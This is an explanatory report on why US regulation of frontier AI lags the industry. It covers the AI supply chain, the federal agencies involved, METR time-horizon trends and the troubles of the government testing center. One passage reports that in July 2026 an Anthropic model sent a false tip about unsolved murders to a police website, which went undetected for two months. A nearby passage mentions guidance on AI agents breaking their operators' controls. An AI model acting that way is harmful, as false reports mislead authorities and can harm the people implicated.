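# Why US regulation of frontier AI lags the industry, and where its guardrails misfit

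## What does the AI industry consist of, and who in Washington oversees it?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write text and software, answer questions in many fields and carry out tasks on a computer. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. No general federal law governs how a company builds or uses them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, lawmakers had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017 and had enacted fewer than 30 by May 2025. Nearly half of those enacted were provisions in spending or defense bills, and none gave any agency broad power over AI.

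Presidents have set some AI policy by executive order. Joe Biden signed a wide-ranging order on AI safety in October 2023, and Donald Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Trump's administration opposed AI regulation, arguing that it would slow innovation. But by mid-2026 it was intervening in individual companies' releases, a pattern that the June 18 issue of Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called a "shadow AI policy".

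Critics of this arrangement complain of regulatory lag, the time between a change in the industry and a government rule that fits it. They also say that many guardrails (legal rules, government tests or conditions that aim to limit harm from AI) assume an industry that works differently from the real one. Some in Washington reply that flexibility suits a fast-moving technology and that a fixed regime could soon look outdated, CNN's Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. To judge between these views, readers need to know something about how companies make a model and which officials can intervene in the process.

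### From chip to user

Suppose an American developer sets out to build a new frontier model called Heron. It starts by ordering chips, which Nvidia designs and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes. Lawfare, a national security law site, places both companies in AI's "infrastructure layer", alongside data centers, cooling and cloud platforms. The two companies decide what to build and, within export law, whom to supply. After the sale, they have no say over Heron and cannot alter it or switch it off.

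The chips go into a data center. Some developers own theirs, but Heron's developer rents, as is common. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes cloud providers as running massive data centers for the companies that make and use models, while depending in turn on chips, networking and energy. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who does what along the AI supply chain, finds that nearly all AI deployments need computing, storage and networks from firms such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The cloud company does not decide what the model learns, but it controls the machines. It can cut off Heron's developer, which would stop the training run or take the model offline until the developer found other machines.

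Heron is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. In training, the network makes a guess about a piece of data, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Someone has to gather and clean those examples first, and companies such as Scale AI and Mercor sell that service. The first large training run, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

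Training produces a "base model", which is a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and the necessary hardware can run Heron or train it further. Whoever controls the file therefore controls the model, and at this point only the developer has the file.

The next stage, post-training, shapes the model's skills and behavior. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains Heron on chosen examples of good work in a domain such as radiology. In reinforcement learning, Heron attempts tasks and the developer rewards the better attempts, judging them by human raters' preferences or, in mathematics and code, by answers that a computer can check. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power during use, and less from making models bigger. Developers also keep fine-tuning after launch, so the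 Heron that customers use in June may have different weights from the one they used in March, under the same name.

The developer can also use Heron to make other models. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher" and cheaply picks up some of the teacher's abilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported fine-tuning cost of about $10,000 for one of the resulting models, excluding pre-training. Distillation requires only the teacher's outputs, not its weights, so an outside customer who collects enough of Heron's answers can attempt it too. Once a student exists, it has its own weights and its own owner, so withdrawing Heron would not affect it.

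The developer's own staff will probably use Heron to write code or help with research before any customer sees it. A company's use of its own model before, or without, public release is called internal deployment. The developer alone decides who may use the model and for what, and can change it or shut it down at will.

To sell Heron, the developer builds other software around it. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A system may also include filters that block harmful requests or answers, and "scaffolding", which is software that lets a model plan ahead and act on a computer. A model that pursues a goal over many steps in this way is an AI agent. Some of Heron's safety features are therefore in its weights, and others are in the surrounding software, which an engineer can change without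 retraining the model.

The developer then chooses how to release Heron, which determines whether it can later withdraw the model. It may offer access through an API (application programming interface), where customers send requests over the internet and the provider's servers run the model and return the answers. The weights stay on those servers, so the developer can add a filter overnight, replace the weights, drop a customer or withdraw Heron from everyone. Or the developer may publish the weights, making Heron an open-weight model that anyone can download, run on their own hardware, retrain and use without the developer's filters. The developer can take down its own download page and publish a better version, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

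Other companies now build on Heron. A legal software firm might fine-tune it on case files, and a hospital supplier might connect it to patient records. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. The paper notes that, unusually, the model provider supplies both the model and the computers on which the customer adapts it, so the two companies make the final product together. The product builder chooses the instructions, tools and marketing. It can withdraw its product or, with some trouble, switch to another company's model, but it cannot change Heron for anyone else through an API.

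Several such builders may work in sequence or in parallel. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, although they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. Users know best what they want the system to do but may know nothing of weaknesses that arose earlier in the chain. The paper concludes that no single actor fully understands how the whole system works or controls the entire chain.

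Heron's chain is simplified in that every step belongs to a different company. In practice, one firm often fills several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot, and that a cloud provider may also train models and sell applications. The same company can then be another firm's supplier in one contract and its customer in the next.

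### Who in Washington can act at each step

An official who wants something from Heron's developer needs either an older statute that happens to apply or the company's consent, which the government can sometimes buy.

The government's clearest power to compel AI companies is over chips, at the start of the supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls, and companies need its license to ship advanced chips to certain countries. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a general law about sensitive goods and technology. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also applied export controls to finished models, and Anthropic took down two models, Fable and Mythos, as a result.

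Another part of the same department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), handles testing. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took its present name in 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not police anyone. Its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in government. It has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and helps companies write voluntary standards. NIST said in May 2026 that the center had completed more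 than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The center is small and has no permanent head. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

Classified testing and cybersecurity run along another line. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work among several offices:

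- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence arm, decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models".
- Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to such models.
- Treasury also sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.
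- CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues binding directives on cyber defense, but these bind civilian federal agencies and not AI companies.
- The National Cyber Director, a White House official, advises on nearly all of this.

The order expressly creates no licensing requirement for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order relies on existing appropriations, which left the source of money for the clearinghouse, among other things, unclear in July.

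These duties have overlapped in practice. Treasury does not directly oversee AI testing, yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the point of contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic. Axios also reported a clash between Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who thought Treasury had become too involved.

The Pentagon's power over the AI industry comes mostly from its purchases, which let it set conditions for companies and punish them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security lists agreements, announced in May, with eight AI companies to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it would not lift its restrictions on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Gold reports that a federal court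 later ruled for removing the designation, with a related case still pending. The government can also set conditions through civilian purchasing. In June, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, was considering privacy and security terms for AI contractors.

Once Heron is built into a product, much more law applies, and nearly all of it predates the product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, whether or not the seller uses AI. Forkast, a trade publication, lists other rules that apply to AI agents depending on the industry, including Securities and Exchange Commission and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rules in finance, the health privacy law HIPAA in medicine, and guidance on discrimination in hiring. A December 2025 executive order told the FTC to explain how consumer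 protection law applies to AI. The guidance was due on March 11, but the agency had still not announced it, according to the April 24 issue of Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

The table sets the federal bodies against Heron's route.

| Step | Who controls it | Federal body | Legal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designer and factory | BIS | Mandatory export licenses |
| Data center and cloud | Cloud company or developer | BIS; NSA, Defense and Energy | Export rules on the chips; voluntary help with security |
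| Pre-training and post-training | Developer | CAISSI, if the developer agrees | Voluntary agreement |
| Internal deployment | Developer | CAISSI and NSA, if the developer agrees | Voluntary agreement; voluntary framework under EO 14409 |
| API release | Developer | CAISSI, NSA, Treasury, CISA; Commerce | Voluntary testing and early access; export controls, as in June 2026 |
| Open-weight release | Developer until publication, then every holder of a copy | CAISSI | Evaluation, which after publication needs no one's consent |
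| Products and agents | Product builder | FTC and sector regulators; Pentagon and other buyers | Consumer protection and sector law; contract terms |
| Use | User | Justice Department | Criminal law on fraud and computer intrusion |

States are not in the table because their laws can apply at almost any step. In their 2025 sessions, legislators in at least 48 states and Puerto Rico had introduced more than 1,000 bills mentioning AI by late April. Most never become law, but the ones that do can bind companies directly. California enacted laws in 2024 that require developers to disclose information about their training data and to mark AI-generated output digitally, and Colorado passed a consumer protection law for AI the same year. The Trump administration wants federal law to override much of this state legislation, which lawyers call preemption. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute,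 so lasting preemption needs Congress or the courts.

In October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the federal effort. The force includes the FTC chairman and the Pentagon's technology chief and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A presidential task force can get agencies to use their existing powers, but only Congress can grant new powers and the money to use them. In September, Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) reported that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow.

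## How far behind is the government, and is being behind always bad?

Legal scholars call the gap between fast-moving technology and slower law the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued that technology was accelerating while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some areas keep obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight. Both problems appear in US regulation of frontier models. The government has applied a 2018 export statute to finished models, and no general federal rule covers internal deployment.

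One of Marchant's examples concerns air pollution. Andrew Askland recounts it in the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which contains Marchant's chapter. Congress wrote requirements for meeting the ozone standard that made sense only under the standard then in force. The same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically, so Congress could have foreseen that an update would make literal enforcement of the requirements absurd.

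David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still control it, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote both phrases in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early knowledge is scarce because a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people build it into products and use it widely. A faster Congress would narrow Marchant's gap but would not resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because it would be legislating before it knew enough about the consequences.

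Collingridge's answer, which Genus and Stirling think most people who cite the dilemma neglect, was that society should prefer technologies and decisions that it can cheaply correct. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost" and listed signs that it will be high: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the space shuttle.

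By these signs, some parts of the AI supply chain are easier to control than others. Filters on an API have a very low control cost. A data center shows every one of Collingridge's warning signs, and published weights are even harder to control because nobody can recall them. So there is no single date after which it is too late to regulate AI, and officials lose less by being late with a rule for chatbots than with one for open-weight models. Genus and Stirling also report criticism that the dilemma divides early from late too simply. AI partly supports this criticism because developers release new models every few months, which gives officials new chances to act early even as the number of data centers and customers' dependence grow.

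### Where the time goes

Regulatory lag has three parts. Time to notice is how long officials take to get reliable knowledge of a change in the industry. Time to act is how long the government then takes to produce a response with some force behind it. Time to correct is how long the government takes to repair or repeal a rule after the first good evidence that it is failing. The ozone requirements were an example of slow correction.

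Shaoshan Liu, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, divides the delay in a similar way in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026). "Embodied AI" means AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Liu's observational lag corresponds to time to notice, and lasts until deployment and its effects on work become reliably visible. Institutional lag corresponds to time to act, and runs from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag runs from measurable damage to wages, hours or regional employment until help arrives. It has no counterpart in the split above, which covers rules to prevent harm, not support for displaced workers. Liu has no separate lag for repairing a bad rule, although he wants thresholds that governments can revise.

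Liu treats a regulatory lag as ending when the government makes a substantive response, which means one that changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment program or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Liu adds that a government may respond quickly to everything it can see and still lag badly if it sees only a small share of what companies are doing.

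On this test, introducing a bill doesn't end the lag, and the voluntary framework under EO 14409 probably doesn't either. Biden's October 2023 order did end it on one point. The order required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government, as Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, recalls in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026). Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office, so that part of the lag was a policy choice.

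The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is a harder case. It passes Liu's test, because the Commerce Department imposed an enforceable obligation. But two weeks later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval for a broad release. Officials had acted within days but still had no rule that fitted the industry, so acting faster does not necessarily close the gap.

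Time to notice is harder to measure, because outsiders seldom learn when a company first had a given capability. Even METR, a nonprofit that specializes in testing frontier models, typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model and skips some releases, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. Officials who read the public version therefore can't see most of the support for METR's conclusions.

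### Policy dates beside capability dates

METR's "time horizon" is the most convenient measure for dating AI capabilities. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much sooner.

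The time horizons below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The other capability measure is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that humans could solve all of the test's environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. The November score comes from ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

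| Period | Federal policy | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Biden signs the order on AI safety | GPT-4, November version: horizon of 3.6 minutes |
| January–February 2025 | Trump rescinds the order | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 60 minutes |
| November 2025–March 2026 | No federal duty to share test results | Claude Opus 4.5: 320 minutes; frontier models under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| May–July 2026 | EO 14409; draft of the Great American AI Act; FRONTIER Act | METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours |
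| November 2026 | Revised version of the bill | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |

Between November 2023 and November 2025, the time horizon METR measured grew almost ninetyfold. The uncertainty is wide (170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5), but the growth is large even at the low end of that range. Over the same two years, the federal government introduced a requirement to share test results and then abolished it.

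Congress moved faster in 2026. House members circulated a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. On July 23 a bipartisan group drew on that draft to introduce the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill on oversight of frontier developers, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said Congress had to make sure the regulatory framework "keeps pace", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The draft led to a bill in about seven weeks, but the bill had not become law by December 5, 135 days after its introduction.

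### How much changes while a rule is on its way

If a capability doubles every *d* days and a rule takes *T* days to come into force, the capability doubles *T*/*d* times in that time, growing by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d*.

METR gives three values for *d*, depending on where the trend starts: 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The middle value fits the doubling "every four months" in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage in November.

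The table uses actual delays in frontier AI policy for *T*, except in the last row, which assumes a two-year rulemaking. Two years is an illustrative round number, not a measured average. Each cell shows the factor by which the length of tasks a model can complete would grow during the delay.

| Delay | *T* in days | *d* = 196 | *d* = 131 | *d* = 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft bill to introduced bill, 2026 | about 49 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
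| Introduced bill to December 5, 2026 | 135 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Biden's order, signing to repeal | 448 | 4.9 | 11 | 33 |
| Repeal to EO 14409 | 498 | 5.8 | 14 | 48 |
| Supposed two-year rulemaking | 730 | 13 | 48 | 290 |

If an agency started the two-year rulemaking when the best model could handle one-hour tasks, the best model could handle 13-hour tasks by the time the rule arrived on the slowest trend, and about 290-hour tasks on the fastest. Over two years, small errors in *d* change the result a lot. METR's uncertainty interval for the middle value runs from 107 to 161 days, so the factor of 48 could be anywhere from 23 to 113.

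METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours provides one rough check on the trend. Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes was about one and a half doublings short of 16 hours, so at the two faster rates, new models should have passed 16 hours between mid-April and late June 2026. METR posted the warning on May 8, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

The formula also assumes that *d* stays constant, but it may be falling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding at Anthropic that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR used a different index for that estimate, so it does not translate directly into task length. But if the doubling time for task length halved, every factor in the table would be squared, and 48 would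 become about 2,300.

Those are alarming numbers, and there are good reasons to discount them.

Biden's order went out of date more slowly than the table suggests, because multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. The statistician William Fithian recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth during the order's life, from GPT-4's 3.6 minutes to the 60 minutes of a model released a month after the repeal, was within this 2-to-30-minute range.

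The horizons are also less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The arithmetic here depends on the doubling time, so such an error should affect it little, but it would matter more for a law that specified a particular horizon.

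METR's time horizons need a larger discount because its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own staff needed done. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, so the gap was widening.

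METR has partly addressed this criticism. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. According to Newsroom America, models asked to design new AI evaluations did not produce one that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. ARC-AGI-3 scores cannot exceed 100%, so a doubling time for the rise from under 1% to 70.3% would not be meaningful. Scores also depend on the setup. Astra scored 100% when ARC Prize ran it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

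These figures don't measure harm or show which rules a new capability would make outdated, and for lawmakers that is the most important omission. A law against fraud does not weaken when models learn to do longer tasks, and neither does a duty to report the theft of model weights. But a rule that lists the hacking tests a dangerous model would pass could be useless within a year. *T*/*d* is best read as a measure of how outdated a rule's factual assumptions will be when it takes effect, so it matters less for rules that make very few.

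### The case for waiting

If a rule's assumptions become outdated so quickly, officials might do better to wait. Bengio and colleagues call this choice the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Advocates of waiting worry about the first risk.

People who defend waiting to regulate can point to the ozone requirements, which tied the law to facts bound to change. Askland describes privacy rules that regulated information technology as it was at one moment, while the technology kept changing. He also considers letting new technologies reach some threshold of impact before lawmakers regulate them, since older legal conventions may thwart a technology they were never meant for.

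Early rules can also favor incumbents. A $5 million audit is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue but may bankrupt a startup. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act try to avoid this by scaling duties to a developer's size, but someone has to choose the cutoffs, and large companies can afford to lobby over them.

Existing law is another reason to hold back. Consumer protection and sector-specific rules already cover AI products, so some new statutes would be redundant. Loesel argues that the Commerce Department's testing center already tests frontier models with developers' consent. Developers could send it any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before launch, without new legislation.

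Loesel's main fear is that a government checkpoint will grow. China began in 2022 by making internet platforms register their algorithms. In 2023 it required security assessments and registration before companies could offer generative AI to the public, and regulators came to withhold approval until a model met their ideological demands. An American president with power over releases could extract political concessions in the same way. China's courts and legislature constrain its regulators far less than America's do, so the comparison proves little by itself. But within weeks of Trump's signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the Foundation for American Innovation was describing the result as licensing in practice, which gives Loesel some support.

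That episode also counts against waiting. Officials took control of releases under pressure, without a statute or a published standard. When Congress doesn't legislate, the executive branch may improvise, and companies find improvised decisions harder to predict and challenge than a mediocre rule.

Naam's figures support the case for waiting more than the Chinese comparison does. If AI's practical abilities grow much more slowly than its test scores, each month of delay adds less risk. This reasoning applies to harms that depend on long, messy work in the real world, but less well to hacking, the ability that prompted the interventions of 2026. A computer can often check whether an attack has succeeded, so developers can train models intensively on such tasks.

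One argument against waiting is that some harms cannot be undone. If a dangerous model's weights are public, a better rule next year will not retrieve them. Technologies, like laws, also become harder to change over time. Askland notes that once a technology is "locked in", meaning that other economic and technical systems depend on it, switching to even an obviously better design may be impossible. He adds that regulators who follow a technology from the start can approve it sooner, because they don't have to start learning about it just before its launch.

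A small calculation puts the two sides on one scale. Let *p* be the chance that a rule written today turns out badly wrong, and *C* the cost of living with the bad rule until someone fixes it. Waiting a year lowers the chance of error to *q*. During that year, society suffers harm *H* that the rule would have prevented. Waiting pays only if

(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *H*.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a year's delay cuts the chance of a bad rule from 50% to 30%, and that a bad rule costs $10 billion (*C*). Waiting is then worth $2 billion, and makes sense if the harm it allows (*H*) is smaller than that. Irreversible harms raise *H*, while faster correction lowers *C*. If Congress could repair the rule in half the time, and the cost fell in proportion, waiting would be worth only $1 billion. This applies Collingridge's point about control cost to the law itself. Liu similarly prefers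 rough, openly revisable triggers to waiting until the damage is fully visible.

The case for waiting is strongest for expensive, hard-to-repeal rules against harms that society can repair. It also depends on *q* falling, which requires someone in government to spend the year finding out what the models can do and which safeguards work. If officials learn nothing in that time, *q* equals *p*, the left side of the inequality is zero, and the delay has no benefit.

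## Why do officials learn late what the companies already know?

Officials who delay regulation to learn more depend largely on a few companies, which hold most of the information. A developer knows its own data and training methods, and it can test a model months before anyone outside can try it. Its staff use the model first, so they are usually the first to see it go wrong. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, point out that developers may not disclose what their internal models can do, which leaves the government unsure how capable the most advanced models are.

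Sometimes the company doesn't know about an incident either. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). A duty to report incidents would not have helped until someone at Anthropic noticed the tip.

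No general federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers incidents in which AI agents, without instructions to do so, take significant actions that break their operator's controls. Its ten practices for developers include "Notify Government", but all ten are voluntary. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, so the state is legally entitled to some information that federal officials have to request.

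Companies have ordinary reasons to withhold information. Their training methods are trade secrets, and a frank account of a failure could become evidence in a lawsuit. Even an invited evaluator may be unable to pass on what it saw, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings show.

The government could rely less on the companies if it employed more people who had built frontier models, but it cannot match the companies' pay. Most civil service salaries are capped at just under $200,000. At the end of 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. CAISI gets $10 million a year, which would cover fewer than seven of those awards. Some researchers will accept much less to work in government, but the experience that qualifies them can also make them look partial to a former employer.

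### The testing center's troubles

The Commerce Department announced the center in November 2023, under Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it, and it published some of what it learned. In December 2024, for example, the institute and its British counterpart published results from joint tests they had run on OpenAI's o1 before its release. Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST, dropping "safety" from its name. By October 2026 it was called CAISSI. Its budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, ABC News reported.

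Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became the center's director in April 2026 and lost the post within days. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which Burns was still going through onboarding when Commerce chose someone else. Both accounts could be true. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year, so a link to the company was a liability.

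The replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists no post of his at an AI developer. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. Sixteen weeks later the center still had no permanent head.

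On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented EO 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on June 26 to let the center publish again. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he argues that open findings help outside researchers and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He cites the Journal article as his source for the pause.

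The center kept publishing after the June order, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". NIST's list of the center's publications includes two evaluations of Chinese models released after the order, another joint study with the British institute, and new guidance for companies. But the center was already publishing little about American models. Since September 2025, the evaluations of named models on that list have concerned Chinese ones. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and most of its work was not public even before anyone ordered a pause.

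Some results for American models are still published as points of comparison. One test in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) measures how far a model gets toward a working attack when given known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 41%, and GLM-5.2, the Chinese model under review, earned 21%. The center tested the American models without the system-level safeguards that are active in the versions sold to the public, so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities.

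In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the center's senior officials would answer to Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. Lutnick had invited the two to co-manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce for the change. In November, the Associated Press described informal reporting to the White House, citing two former officials.

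Critics quoted in the ABC News story fear that the White House could politicize decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, or soften findings to please the industry. Others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. The center may have had less independence to lose than the critics think. The president can dismiss the secretary of its parent department, and if press accounts are right, the White House had already removed one director and stopped some reports. The lack of a written chain of command is a more serious worry, because without one Congress cannot easily establish who suppressed a finding.

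The hopeful reading is also partly right, because test results are more useful when they reach the people who decide whether to hold up a release. But Congress appropriates the money, and the center's allocation was still $10 million in November. Access that depends on particular officials can also end quickly. Less than six weeks after the Reuters story, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*, reported that Cairncross was out.

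### Findings that stay where they are

Information can also stop circulating after it reaches the government. Under EO 14409, a classified process measures models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A commentary in Tech Policy Press objects that this leaves the most important judgments to a secretive agency, where outsiders cannot contest them.

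Some secrecy is necessary. A detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out would help attackers. Test questions need protection too, because models score misleadingly well on widely distributed tests they have been exposed to, as a Scale AI executive explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But officials can publish scores without releasing the questions, as the center did in the GLM-5.2 report, which includes results from an unreleased programming test.

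Classification makes warnings harder to act on. A hospital or a water utility cannot patch a weakness that its staff lack the clearance to read about. CISA is supposed to pass usable warnings to such organizations, but budget cuts removed about a third of its workforce, roughly 1,000 people, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. A 75-day shutdown of its parent department then furloughed those who remained. By May 2026 the agency planned to hire more than 300 people.

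### What Congress can find out for itself

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on new technology, under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. It stopped funding the office in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting spending. Critics said the office's studies took too long and duplicated other work. The complaint about speed had merit, because a full assessment could take a year or two, and on any of METR's trends, the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows several-fold in that time. Congress never repealed the law that set up the office, so it could reopen it by funding it again.

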